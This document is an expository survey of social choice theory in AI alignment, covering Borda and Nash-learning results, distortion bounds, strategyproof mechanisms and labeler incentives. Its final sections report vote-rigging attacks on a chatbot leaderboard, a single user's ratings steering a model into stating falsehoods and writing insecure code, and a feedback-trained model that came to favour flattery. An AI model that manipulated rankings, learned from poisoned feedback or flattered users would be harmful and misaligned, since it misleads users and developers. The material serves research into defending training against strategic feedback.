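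Changing the data can make a linear reward respect unanimity. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the reward does so if the comparisons cover every direction in feature space evenly, all the feature differences have the same length, and at least two people have different preferences. A developer can rescale the lengths easily, but covering the directions evenly may require reweighting the comparisons or collecting new ones. Even with data that meets these conditions, the reward can contradict the majority on some pairs when another linear reward would agree with the majority on all of them.

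Another remedy is to change the rule. Micha's (2025) short summary of the original paper describes a variant of Copeland's rule that always respects unanimity and follows the majority on every pair whenever some available reward function can. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) offers a practical algorithm for linear rewards. The algorithm doesn't rule out violations of these two requirements, but it violated them less often than the Bradley-Terry fit on both synthetic and real preference data.

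This failure may matter little with large groups of labelers, who will rarely agree unanimously. Hollender and Kraiczy think it matters more for methods such as Constitutional AI, where a few written principles take the place of voters. A response could then get a higher reward than one that is both more helpful and less toxic.

### How far practice departs from the theorem

The Borda theorem assumes that the developer knows how the whole population would judge every pair of responses. In practice, a language model often writes new responses for each comparison, so a response may appear in only one comparison, judged by one labeler. The reward model has to predict all the other comparisons from similar texts, and generalise to new prompts and to users who may differ from the labelers. Limited data, as well as the shared parameters, can therefore make its ranking differ from the Borda ranking.

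Direct Preference Optimization still applies the Borda rule, even though it skips the separate reward model. It minimises the same loss, but replaces each response's score with a measure of how much training has raised that response's probability. Under the same idealised assumptions, the responses with the highest Borda scores therefore see the largest proportional gains in probability.

Even when the theorem holds exactly, the winner depends on the developer's sampling method as well as the labelers' preferences. The sampling method determines which rivals a response is likely to face, and that affects its Borda score. Suppose A makes up half of the sampled responses, and B and C make up the other half. A wins if C is less than a tenth of the whole sample, and B wins if C is more than a tenth. A developer could change the winner by changing how much randomness the language model uses when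 it writes the responses.

An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, argue that loss functions act as implicit rules for combining preferences, whether or not developers acknowledge it. To identify the rule, an auditor would need to know the loss function and also how the developer sampled the responses, how many labelers judged each pair, and whether the developer kept every answer or only the majority's.

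## How much welfare is lost when only comparisons are observed?

A comparison shows which response a person prefers but not by how much, so any method meant to achieve high average utility has to work with incomplete information. A developer who knows which voting rule a training method applies can't tell from the rule alone how well off people are with the winner.

Suppose people choose between responses X and Y under the Bradley-Terry model, with a choice sharpness η of 5. For 19.9 percent of them, X has a utility of 1 and Y has a utility of 0. For the rest, X has a utility of 0 and Y has a utility of 0.1. The minority picks X 99 percent of the time and the majority picks it 38 percent of the time, so X wins half of all comparisons. In a second population, the utilities of X and Y are swapped, and X again wins half. If each person makes one anonymous comparison, the two populations produce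 the same data however many people answer. But the average utility is higher for X in the first population (0.20 versus 0.08) and for Y in the second.

The enthusiasts' preference is ten times as strong as the others', but it moves their choices only four times as far from 50-50 because the logistic curve flattens. Halpern and colleagues note that this ambiguity is unavoidable unless the probability of choosing a response increases linearly with the difference in utility.

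### The loss that no method can avoid

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure the loss by dividing the average utility of the best possible policy by that of the policy a method produces. The method's *distortion* is the largest value this ratio can take in any population. A distortion of 2 means that the method's policy always achieves at least half of the best possible average utility. The analysis assumes that all utilities lie between 0 and 1, that everyone has the same η, and that the number of people is unlimited. It also treats each prompt separately, so it leaves out errors in generalising from one prompt to another.

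In the example above, a method could hedge by giving X and Y equal probability. The average utility would be 0.14 in both populations, and the ratio only 1.43. Hedging works badly when there are many responses. Suppose a fifth of people give one special response a utility of 1 and 99 others a utility of 0, while everyone else gives the special response 0 and each of the others 0.1. Every pair now ties, so a method can do no better than guess which response is special. It gets an average utility of about 0.08 when 0.20 was possible, a ratio of 2.45. With more responses and a smaller minority, whose opponents care even less, the ratio approaches

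$$\frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}.$$

This distortion is 1.08 when η is 1, 2.53 when η is 5 and 5.00 when η is 10. No method can guarantee a lower distortion if each person makes only one comparison. If people make several, an elaborate method might identify the special response from patterns within each person's answers. But the bound still applies to every method that, when a response loses to all the others by majority, gives it at most an equal share of the probability. These methods include RLHF and most voting rules that people take seriously.

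The bound gets worse as labelers become more reliable, because only the randomness in their choices reveals how strong their preferences are. Someone who hardly cares picks almost at random. In the older theory of distortion, where people never make mistakes, the best possible guarantee gets worse as the number of alternatives grows, and the Borda rule has no guarantee at all. Gölz and colleagues consider the new bound quite reasonable by comparison. If people choose the worst possible response over the best one 1 percent of the time, η is about 4.6 and the bound is 2.34.

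### Bounding the curve with straight lines

To show what a method does achieve, Gölz and colleagues trap the logistic curve between two lines. For utility differences from 0 to 1, the curve lies below its tangent at 0, which has a slope of η/4, and above the straight line that joins its two ends, which has a slope of σ(η) − ½. When η is 5, these slopes are 1.25 and 0.493. If a person prefers $x$ to $y$, the tangent limits how far above one half the probability of choosing $x$ can be. If the person prefers $y$, the other line shows how far below one half it must be. A single inequality covers both cases:

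$$\Pr(x \succ y) - \tfrac{1}{2} \;\le\; \tfrac{\eta}{4}\,u(x) - \left(\sigma(\eta)-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)u(y).$$

The right-hand side is linear in the utilities, so the inequality also holds for a whole population, with the win rate on the left and average utilities on the right. So if $x$ wins at least half of its comparisons with $y$, the average utility of $y$ is at most 1.25/0.493 = 2.53 times that of $x$, the same factor as in the lower bound. The average utility of a Condorcet winner is therefore within that factor of the best response's.

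The Borda rule, which RLHF applies in the idealised setting, has a weaker guarantee. A Borda winner only has to do well against the average rival, so the proof uses the inequality twice, which squares the factor, giving 6.4 when η is 5. Gölz and colleagues also construct a population and three responses, a, b and c, for which the Borda rule does worse than the optimum. Nearly all the responses that labelers see are b. Response c narrowly beats b, while a only ties with b, so c has the highest Borda score. But a beats c head to head, and when η is 5, a's average utility can be about 3.5 times c's. For large η, the ratio is close to η, which is twice the unavoidable loss.

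### When the training data come from a different model

These figures for RLHF leave out the penalty for departing from the reference policy. To account for it, Gölz and colleagues replace the penalty with a fixed limit on the KL divergence, which they show is equivalent, and compare each method with the best policy within that limit. They prove that RLHF's distortion can then grow exponentially with η.

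A simplified version of their example has the following utilities, again with η at 5:

| Share of people | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.97 |

Suppose 99 percent of the responses in the comparison data are c, and a and b share the rest equally. But the reference policy produces a and b equally often and almost never produces c. Against c, b wins 3.6 percent of the time and a wins 3.2 percent, so b gets the higher reward. The KL limit keeps c rare but allows the model to switch entirely to a or to b. RLHF therefore trains the model to produce b, which has less than a sixth of a's average utility, although 71 percent of people would choose a over b if asked. When η is 10, a similar population with an enthusiastic minority of only 0.016 percent can make a's average utility more than 600 times b's.

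A developer might create a milder version of this situation by reusing comparisons between a stronger model's responses to train a weaker one. Gölz and colleagues also show that if the two responses in a pair aren't drawn independently, RLHF's distortion has no upper limit, whatever the value of η. They are concerned about Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where visitors choose between responses from two anonymous language models, because it ranked models with the same Bradley-Terry fit and deliberately showed new and highly ranked models more often.

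Oko, Ulichney and colleagues replied in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026) that the exponential loss comes from the mismatch between the comparison data and the reference policy rather than from RLHF itself. They analyse a version of RLHF that clips rewards to a fixed range. Let $B$ be an upper bound on the natural logarithm of the ratio of a response's frequency in the data to its frequency under the reference policy. For penalty strengths in what they call a representative regime, the distortion is of order $\eta B$, up to logarithmic factors. Because of the logarithm, even a maximum ratio of 1,000 gives a $B$ of only about 6.9. If the data come from the reference policy, the distortion is of order $\eta$, which is the best possible up to a constant.

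The two results are compatible, and together they suggest that developers should collect comparisons of responses from the model they are about to train. The conference summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* concludes that RLHF does not usually break down just because users disagree. That seems fair for average utility, but a guarantee "up to a constant" could still allow a loss that users would notice, and the result depends on clipping.

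### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

Another remedy is to stop giving each response a single score. Responses can instead be compared through a zero-sum game in which two players each name a response, possibly at random. The first player's payoff is the share of people who prefer the first player's response minus the share who prefer the second's, and the second player loses whatever the first gains. A *maximal lottery* is a probability distribution over responses that no opponent can beat on average. John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that every such game has one, and Germain Kreweras proposed using maximal lotteries for voting in 1965.

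Take the majority cycle from Mishra's illustration, in which output 1 beats output 2 by a margin of 0.1, 2 beats 3 by 0.5, and 3 beats 1 by 0.4. If a player names the outputs with probabilities $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$, the player's average payoffs against an opponent who always names 1, 2 or 3 are

$$0.4\,p_3 - 0.1\,p_2, \qquad 0.1\,p_1 - 0.5\,p_3, \qquad 0.5\,p_2 - 0.4\,p_1.$$

All three are zero when the probabilities are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, so these probabilities form the maximal lottery. Output 1 gets half of the probability even though it wins narrowly and loses heavily, because output 2 easily beats output 3, the only output that beats output 1. Adding an exact copy of a response doesn't disturb the result, but Halpern and colleagues warn that adding a near-copy can, however close it is to the original.

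*Nash learning from human feedback*, by Rémi Munos and colleagues, applies this game to whole policies. The developer trains a model to predict which of two responses people will prefer. The policy then competes against versions of itself until no rival can produce responses that people prefer to its own more than half the time. The training penalizes both sides for departing from the reference policy.

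Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning meets the lower bound exactly, with or without the penalty. No permitted rival wins more than half of its comparisons with the Nash policy, including the policy with the highest average utility. By the straight-line inequality, that policy's average utility is therefore at most 2.53 times the Nash policy's when η is 5. In the example with a, b and c, Nash learning would compare a with b directly and choose a.

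The proof doesn't depend on how often the developer samples each pair, but it requires accurate win rates for all of them. In that example, labelers would compare a with b only about once in every 20,000 comparisons, so a developer with mismatched data would need a lot of it. The bound also describes the worst case, so it doesn't show that Nash learning gives people more welfare than RLHF in a typical population, particularly if the developer has already followed the advice about where to collect comparisons.

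### High averages and neglected groups

Distortion does not measure how utility is distributed among people. In the first population above, a policy that always gives X has a distortion of 1, the best possible score, but leaves four fifths of the people with a utility of zero. Gölz and colleagues acknowledge that high average utility is necessary but not sufficient for a diverse population.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend the guarantee to groups within the population. A chatbot often knows something about its users, for example from their settings or earlier conversations, and can answer different users differently. If the groups don't overlap, the developer can run Nash learning separately on each. But a user who is old, a parent and a coffee expert belongs to three groups and can receive only one lottery over responses.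 Treating every combination of memberships as its own group would require up to $2^K$ lotteries for $K$ groups (more than a million for 20 groups), and most combinations would have very little data.

The method keeps one lottery and one weight for each group, and gives each user a weighted mix of the lotteries for that user's groups. After the user makes a comparison, it updates all of those groups at once, raising a group's weight if its lottery seems to do better than the mix. With enough data, no group's members would on average prefer any single lottery to what they already receive. The straight-line inequality then gives every group the same guarantee that Nash learning gives the population. The data required grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but is inversely proportional to the size of the smallest group.

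The guarantee improves if group membership helps predict what people want. When nearly all of a group's members share a favourite response and the policy can choose it, the group's distortion approaches 1. If membership doesn't help predict preferences, the original bound can't be improved.

Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They treated the ratings as utilities, simulated one comparison per person, and used other people's ratings to evaluate the resulting policy. The six overlapping groups were the whole population, plus groups based on age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home. The table shows the distortion of whichever group fared worst, averaged over many runs.

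| Method | Worst-group distortion |
|---|---|
| Group-conditioned learning | 1.08 |
| No training, all coffees equally likely | 1.12 |
| The same algorithm with only one group | 1.25 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 |

Both methods that learned one lottery for everyone raised the population's average utility, but they left several groups worse off than if the coffee had been chosen at random. Group-conditioned learning avoided this, though its advantage over no training was small. In these runs people always chose the coffee they had rated higher, and the theory gives no guarantee for that case. Adding realistic noise (η = 4) barely changed the results, which were 1.09 for group-conditioned learning and 1.27 for Nash learning. A second test used ratings that a language model, playing different personas, gave to six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" The results were 1.07 for group-conditioned learning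 and 1.36 for Nash learning.

This is encouraging evidence from a small problem. The researchers chose the coffee groups by judgment after some exposure to the data, and choosing among four coffees is much simpler than writing text. The guarantee covers only groups that the developer has named in advance, and it compares each group's result with that of the best single lottery for that group. It doesn't make groups equally well off, and some members of a group can still be neglected, just as some members of a population can be under an ordinary distortion guarantee.

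### Asking for a little more

The lower bound assumes that the developer sees only one choice per person and knows nothing about how utilities for different responses are related. In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) relax the second assumption by treating each person's utility as a weighted sum of a response's features, as Wojtowicz and colleagues do. A single comparison per person is then enough to find the response with the highest average utility.

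Suppose a developer shows each person two responses that differ in a random mix of features. Each person chooses the response that better fits their own weights, so the difference between the chosen and rejected responses points, on average, in the direction of those weights. Averaging these differences over many people gives the population's average weights, up to a known constant. This method assumes that everyone's weights are on the same scale, set by convention so that the squares of each person's weights add up to 1. That assumption excludes a population in which a few people care intensely about everything and the rest care about nothing. The method also requires the developer to be able to find a pair of responses that differ in any chosen mix of features.

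Even in this model, one comparison per person isn't enough to apply a rule that accounts for inequality. Halpern and colleagues point out that a 50-50 result may mean that everyone is indifferent or that people are evenly split between strong opposing preferences. Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per person reveal the full distribution of weights, because the developer can see which answers came from the same person. The developer can then maximise Nash welfare, or average utility minus a penalty for how widely utilities vary. A single comparison is also enough if people can report that their preference is strong. Halpern and colleagues cite a similar result for questions that ask people to pick the best of three responses, since that answer depends on how one person feels about all three.

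These methods require the developer to record which answers came from the same person, or to change the question. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording how long each choice takes. It uses the *drift-diffusion model* from psychology, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold for one option or the other. The evidence drifts faster when the difference in utility is larger, so people choose more quickly when their preference is strong. If the developer ignores the times, the model predicts the same choices as Bradley-Terry.

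In the first population from the start of this section, the enthusiasts for X would decide quickly and everyone else slowly. The model implies that choices of X would take about a quarter less time, on average, than choices of Y. In the second population, choices of Y would be faster. Response times would therefore distinguish two populations whose choices are identical.

Echenique and colleagues turn this into an estimate of the average utility difference by weighting each choice according to its response time. They prove that the estimate becomes exact as the number of people grows, even if each person is anonymous and chooses only once. The developer doesn't need to know the threshold in advance, because the distribution of very fast responses reveals it. On simulated data and on real choices between smaller payments sooner and larger payments later, the method did as well as one that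 was given the threshold, while an estimate from choices alone stayed biased regardless of the amount of data.

The main result assumes that everyone has the same threshold. If some labelers are hastier than others, the method would overestimate how strongly they feel. Choosing between two payments takes little reading, whereas the time a labeler spends on two long responses depends on their length and difficulty as well as on how much the labeler cares. Standard datasets of chatbot comparisons don't record response times, so nobody has yet shown that these times still indicate strength of preference in that setting. Asking the same labeler a second question avoids the timing problem, and it costs little if the developer keeps the two answers linked.

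## Can people be given a reason to report their preferences truthfully?

Asking labelers a second question, or asking how strongly they feel, helps only if they answer honestly, and some aggregation rules reward dishonest answers. Suppose five people choose between A, B and C by the Borda rule, with 2 points for a first place, 1 for a second and 0 for a third. Three of them rank the alternatives A, B, C and two rank them B, A, C, so A wins by 8 points to 7. If one of those two reports B, C, A instead, A loses a point and ties with B at 7. If ties go to B, the person who lied gets their first choice. If both of them lie, B wins by 7 to 6 without a tie-break.

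The other three can retaliate by reporting A, C, B. A then wins again with 6 points, but C, which everyone actually ranks last, comes second with 5. If each side had three people, all three alternatives would tie.

In *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, Conitzer and Walsh give several reasons to worry about strategic voting. A popular alternative can lose because people expect it to lose and don't want to waste their votes, and afterwards nobody can tell how popular it was. Well-informed people can vote more effectively than everyone else. Even if everyone is equally good at manipulating, the effort they put into it is wasted.

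### Dominant strategies and the revelation principle

Reporting truthfully is a *dominant strategy* for a person if no other report would get them a better result, whatever the others report. In a strategyproof mechanism, this holds for everyone, so nobody has to guess what the others will report.

The *revelation principle* shows that if a procedure gives everyone a dominant strategy, even one with several rounds of voting or bargaining, then simply asking people for their preferences can produce the same outcomes. A developer could build a program that asks people for their preferences, works out each person's dominant strategy in the original procedure, and plays it for them. Lying to the program would only make it play the wrong strategy, so telling the truth is dominant in the new mechanism. Therefore, if no strategyproof mechanism can produce some pattern of outcomes, no other procedure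 with dominant strategies can produce it either.

Conitzer and Walsh describe a weaker version of the principle for procedures in which each person's strategy is best only on average, given what they believe about the others. Honesty is then best only on average too. They also criticize the principle for assuming that people can compute their best strategy. When people can't, a mechanism that leaves room for lying sometimes does strictly better than any truthful one.

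### The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem

Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, confirmed a conjecture that every significant voting system without an element of chance is open to manipulation. The economist Mark Satterthwaite proved the same result independently. Their theorem covers any rule that takes everyone's ranking and picks exactly one winner without using chance. If people may submit any ranking, and at least three alternatives can win under some profile or other, the rule must be one of the following:

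- *dictatorial*: one particular person always gets their favourite among the alternatives that can win; or
- *manipulable*: in at least one profile, somebody can get a result they prefer by misreporting.

The theorem doesn't apply to majority rule between two alternatives, because only two can win. It applies to instant runoff, ranked pairs and Copeland's rule once they have a fixed way of breaking ties.

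The theorem is closely related to Arrow's. We can use a strategyproof rule under which every alternative can win to build a group ranking. To compare X with Y, we move both to the top of every ballot, keep each person's order of the two, and see which one wins. (One of them must win, because a strategyproof rule of this kind never picks an alternative if there is another that everyone prefers.) Suppose that one person reorders the alternatives below X and Y, and the winner changes from X to Y. If that person prefers Y, somebody with the original ranking could gain by submitting the reordered one. If the person prefers X, somebody with the reordered ranking could gain by submitting the original. A strategyproof rule allows neither, so only people's rankings of X against Y can matter, which is Arrow's condition of independence of irrelevant alternatives. The constructed ranking also meets his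 other conditions, so it must have a dictator.

### Letting chance decide

The theorem does not cover rules that choose among alternatives by lottery, so Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, asked which of these rules are strategyproof. He counted a rule as strategyproof only if lying can never raise anyone's expected utility, whatever utilities underlie their ranking.

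Two simple rules give people no reason to misreport their preferences. Random dictatorship adopts the favourite of a randomly chosen person. The other rule picks two alternatives at random and holds a majority vote between them. Under the second rule, a false ranking matters only if it reverses the order of the two alternatives picked, and then it can only help the one the voter likes less.

Gibbard proved that every strategyproof rule for rankings without ties is a random mixture of rules, each of which either lets only one person's ballot affect the result or lets only two fixed alternatives win. If there are at least three alternatives, and the rule must never choose one when everyone prefers the same other alternative, only random dictatorships are left. He considered all mixtures of the two kinds "grossly defective as a way of making community decisions". For instance, a rule that draws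 two alternatives from a hat can draw two terrible ones.

One of the mixtures draws two alternatives at random and lets one randomly chosen person pick between them. Each alternative wins with a probability proportional to its Borda score. With honest ballots in the example above, A wins with probability 8/15 and B with probability 7/15. If one of B's supporters reports B, C, A, B's probability stays at 7/15, and A loses 1/15 to C, the liar's last choice. The same lie helped the liar when the highest score won, but it hurts the liar under this rule. The drawback is that A, the Condorcet winner, wins only slightly more than half the time.

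Every strategyproof rule has a drawback of this kind. In *Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency and Efficiency for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes*, Brandt, Lederer and Romen note that Gibbard's theorem rules out any strategyproof rule that always selects the Condorcet winner. Maximal lotteries always select it, so people can manipulate them.

People often find several chatbot responses equally acceptable, as the Malaysian participants in *Hidden Consensus* did. Random dictatorship then also needs a way to choose among a person's favourites. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) shows that no extension of random dictatorship that allows ties is both efficient and strategyproof, even under a much weaker definition of strategyproofness.

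### Choosing the median

Restricting preferences works better than adding chance when the restriction is realistic. If preferences are single-peaked, the group can ask each person for only their favourite option and choose the median. Suppose five parents want a school to start at 7:30, 8:00, 8:30, 9:00 and 9:15, so the median is 8:30. The parent who wants 9:00 can't make the start later by asking for 10:00, because the median would still be 8:30. Asking for a time before 8:30 would make the start earlier.

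Choosing the average would reward exaggeration. If everyone reports truthfully, the average is 8:27, but the same parent could raise it to 9:00 by asking for 11:45.

The economist Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that a group can adjust the median and keep it strategyproof by adding votes fixed in advance. If the district adds two permanent votes for 9:30, the median of the seven votes is 9:00. The fixed votes don't depend on what parents report, so parents still can't gain by lying. Moulin also proved that, among rules that use only people's favourites and treat everyone alike, these adjusted medians are the only strategyproof ones. The district can therefore favour later starts openly, but somebody has to decide where the fixed votes go.

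Conitzer and Walsh warn that a group can't get this result by rejecting ballots that aren't single-peaked, since that only forces some people to lie. The method also becomes fragile when a decision has several parts. A group can vote on each part separately if people's views on one don't depend on the others, but the Stanford textbook chapter *Aggregation* notes that the combined result may be inefficient. Suppose each of three families wants a different extra bus stop. Each stop is worth 3 to the family that wants it and -1 to each of the others, because it makes their journeys longer. Every stop loses by two votes to one, although building all three would leave each family better off by 1. Often the parts also depend on each other. *Aggregation* gives the example of chatbot responses that can't be very helpful without some risk of harm.

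### Making people pay for their influence

Using payments is another way around the theorem, because it also restricts preferences. It assumes that everyone prefers to pay less and that money can express how much they care about an outcome. The economists William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves developed the standard method, known as VCG. It chooses the alternative with the highest total reported value, then charges each person for the loss their presence imposes on everyone else.

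| Person | Value of X | Value of Y | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Q | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| R | 0 | 3 | 0 |

X wins by 10 to 9. Without P, Y would have won, which is worth 9 to the others, so P pays 9 and has a net gain of 1. Q and R pay nothing because X would still have won if either had not taken part.

P can't reduce the bill by reporting less than 10. Any report above 9 leads to the same outcome and the same payment, and any report below 9 loses X. Q could make Y win by reporting 8, for a total of 11. But Q would then pay 7, which is the 10 P loses minus the 3 R gains, for something worth 6 to Q. If R exaggerated enough to make Y win, R would pay 4 for something worth 3.

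In general, let $b_j(x)$ be the value that person $j$ reports for alternative $x$, and let $x^*$ be the alternative with the highest total. Person $i$ pays

$$p_i = \max_x \sum_{j\neq i} b_j(x) \;-\; \sum_{j\neq i} b_j(x^*).$$

The first term doesn't depend on what person $i$ reports. Apart from that term, person $i$ ends up with their own value for $x^*$ plus the value everyone else reports for it. An honest report makes the mechanism maximise this sum, so lying can't increase it.

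In this example, P's payment of 9 has to leave the group, because if Q and R shared it, Q could report 6.9, raise P's payment to 9.9 and collect half the increase. But if the money leaves, the three people gain only 1 in total, whereas choosing Y without payments would have given them 9. *Aggregation* notes that in some other settings the payments fall short and the organiser has to subsidise the mechanism. The payments matter less in a large population, where one person rarely changes the result and most people pay nothing. But then people also have little reason to work out what a policy is worth to them.

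Wealth is a more serious problem for an AI that is supposed to represent everyone. VCG maximises the total amount people are willing to pay. If P is so rich that 10 dollars matter to P no more than 1 dollar does to Q or R, X still wins, although Y would do far more good. Money provides the common scale needed to add utilities, but on that scale a rich person's mild wish can outweigh a poor person's urgent need. Some values can't be expressed in money at all. A parent may care more about a safe route to school than about everything they own, but can't credibly offer more than they own. Someone who thinks a policy is immoral may refuse to name a price, and the mechanism would then count their objection as zero.

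The method is also vulnerable to collusion. Suppose Q and R agree to report 11 each, so that Y wins by 22 to 10. If either report were removed, Y would still win by 11 to 10, so neither Q nor R pays anything. One person with two accounts could do the same, even if Y were worth only 1 to them.

### Judgments that nobody can check

Developers also ask for judgments, such as whether an answer is accurate or offensive. If they can check some of these judgments, they can pay for accuracy with a *proper scoring rule*, which gives people the highest expected reward for reporting what they believe. Such a rule doesn't guarantee effort. *Aggregation* describes an experiment by Jason Hartline and colleagues on students who grade each other's work. A student who gave every assignment 80 percent could score 96 percent for accuracy without telling good work from bad. The researchers then looked for scoring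 rules that widened the gap between the scores for careful and lazy grading.

When nobody can check a labeler's report, it can only be compared with other labelers' reports. Paying labelers to agree penalizes those who notice rare problems. Suppose 90 percent of answers are sound, and each labeler independently judges correctly 80 percent of the time. A labeler who judges an answer flawed should still expect a 62 percent chance that another labeler will call it sound, so reporting the flaw lowers the chance of agreement.

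*Peer prediction*, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, corrects for this. The developer converts each report into a forecast of what another labeler will say, and pays the labeler according to its accuracy. "Flawed" becomes a 62 percent forecast that the other labeler will say "sound", and "sound" becomes a 78 percent forecast. Suppose the payment is 1 minus the squared error of the forecast. If the other labeler is honest, a labeler who saw a flaw expects 0.763 from reporting it and 0.735 from hiding it.

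But honesty is only an equilibrium here, not a dominant strategy. If everyone says "sound" without reading, each labeler earns 0.95, compared with an average of 0.81 when everyone is honest. The developer also has to know how often flaws occur and how reliable labelers are.

The *Bayesian truth serum*, which the psychologist Dražen Prelec published in 2004, removes that last requirement. Each person gives an answer and also predicts how other people will answer. An answer earns

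$$\log\frac{\text{share of people who gave it}}{\text{average predicted share}},$$

where the average is geometric, and people earn a further reward for accurate predictions. If 30 percent call a joke offensive and the average prediction was 20 percent, that answer earns 0.41, while "not offensive" earns −0.13. The method relies on the idea that people treat their own opinion as evidence about others. Someone who finds the joke offensive will expect more people to agree than someone who doesn't, and so should expect their own view to be more common than the average prediction. The proof requires a large number of people who share the same background beliefs and differ only in their own reactions, which is doubtful for a politically divided population. Honesty is again only an equilibrium.

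Both methods also assume that people care only about the reward. A labeler who wants to change how a chatbot talks about abortion may give up a few cents to do it.

### Does difficulty protect a rule?

Most rules can be manipulated in principle, but manipulation might be too hard in practice. John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick first proposed this defence in 1989. Manipulating the Borda rule is easy for one person who knows all the other votes. They put their preferred alternative first, then fill each lower place with any alternative that doesn't stop it from winning. The same problem is *NP-hard* for two people working together, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. Instant runoff is NP-hard to manipulate even for one person.

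Conitzer and Walsh explain why this hardness protects very little against manipulation. NP-hardness describes the worst case, and ordinary cases can be easy. One algorithm often found manipulations of instant runoff quickly, even with hundreds of alternatives. A simple method for manipulating the Borda rule never needs more than one manipulator above the minimum. With few alternatives, a computer can easily try every ballot, since there are only 120 possible rankings of five alternatives and about 3.6 million of ten.

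Not knowing how others will vote is a better barrier to manipulation. *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information* (Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit, 2024) describes training over 100,000 small neural networks to manipulate eight voting rules in elections with 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 candidates. The networks saw only partial information, such as which candidate would win each head-to-head vote. They learned to gain a lot by manipulating the Borda rule, but much less by manipulating instant runoff, Split Cycle and a related Condorcet method called Minimax. NP-hardness was a poor guide to which rules would resist manipulation, because the networks also learned to manipulate an NP-hard rule called Nanson under two of the three models of voters' preferences.

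These networks were tiny by current standards, so their failures don't show what a capable AI assistant could do. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of whether language models that know all the other votes can find a false ballot that gets the voter a better result, but it reports only baselines. In elections where such a ballot existed, picking a ballot at random found one 22 percent of the time. An assistant that can write and run a short program could find one every time in elections this small. In larger elections, it would also need to predict how people will vote, which polls or past data could help it do.

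Under a strategyproof mechanism, an assistant's skill at strategy gives its user no advantage if the assistant recognises that honesty is best. *Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) tested this with four older models, chosen because they still made mistakes, whereas more capable models were already close to truthful. In one task, the models acted as students ranking schools under a matching procedure in which honesty is a dominant strategy. Briefly explaining that a rejected application just moves to the student's next choice cut the average error in the models' rankings from 4.2 percent to 0.2 percent. Prompts to plan ahead or think about opponents made the models' decisions worse overall.

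Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, found that language models acting for people in matching markets reported preferences truthfully much more often than human subjects had in comparable experiments. But one strategyproof procedure, in which nobody can gain by misreporting, didn't always produce more truthful reports than a procedure without that guarantee. Making a procedure strategyproof therefore doesn't ensure that AI delegates will report truthfully, just as it doesn't ensure that people will.

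AI assistants could also make it easier for large groups to manipulate a vote together. Conitzer and Walsh report that, for a very broad class of voting rules and under some assumptions about how votes are distributed, the size a coalition needs to change the result grows with the square root of the number of voters. A coalition well below that size can almost never change the result, while one well above it almost always can. For a million voters, the square root is 1,000, and a popular assistant could give the same voting advice to far more people than that. The figure is only a rough guide, because real opinions aren't random draws.

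A person with enough AI-run accounts could change the result under the median rule without persuading anybody, since extra votes for a late start move the median. According to Conitzer and Walsh, rules that give nobody a reason to vote more than once are even more limited than strategyproof ones, and assuming single-peaked preferences is no longer an appealing solution. A developer who collects preferences online would therefore have to verify that each account belongs to a different person.

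## Can an AI's training be made resistant to strategic feedback?

Real people, as well as fake accounts, can distort feedback. A paid labeler might mark down answers that conflict with their politics. A user might reward a chatbot for breaking its rules, and an organised group might rate every answer about abortion the same way. A company might want its own model to top a public ranking. Defences against this have drawbacks, so it matters how often it happens.

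### How much strategic feedback is there?

Companies have an obvious motive to manipulate AI leaderboards. According to Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, every major lab uses the site formerly called Chatbot Arena, and its paid evaluation service earns revenue at an annual rate of $100 million. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) found that about a thousand votes could change the ranking in an offline copy of the site without defences. The researchers then worked with the site's developers on defences that made the attack much more expensive. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) found that a few hundred rigged votes were enough to raise a model's rank in experiments on about 1.7 million real votes. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) examines a method in which the manipulator casts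 no false votes and only chooses questions that suit the favoured model.

These simulations show that a company could have rigged a ranking cheaply, but they don't show that any company did.

*LLM Hypnosis* (2025) describes an experiment in which a single user, who could only write prompts and rate answers, got a model to state falsehoods and write insecure code for other users. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reports a real conversation in which a user praised answers that the model's safety training should have prevented. That user may have liked the answers, in which case the feedback was honest, but a developer still wouldn't want the model to learn from it.

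Much of the skew in real feedback is not strategic. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on chatbots in commercial use, found that people tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot is thanking them or saying goodbye. They rarely give one to a clarifying question, even when the question is useful. A model trained to predict these ratings therefore favoured flattery and long answers, and the developers stopped using it as a direct training target.

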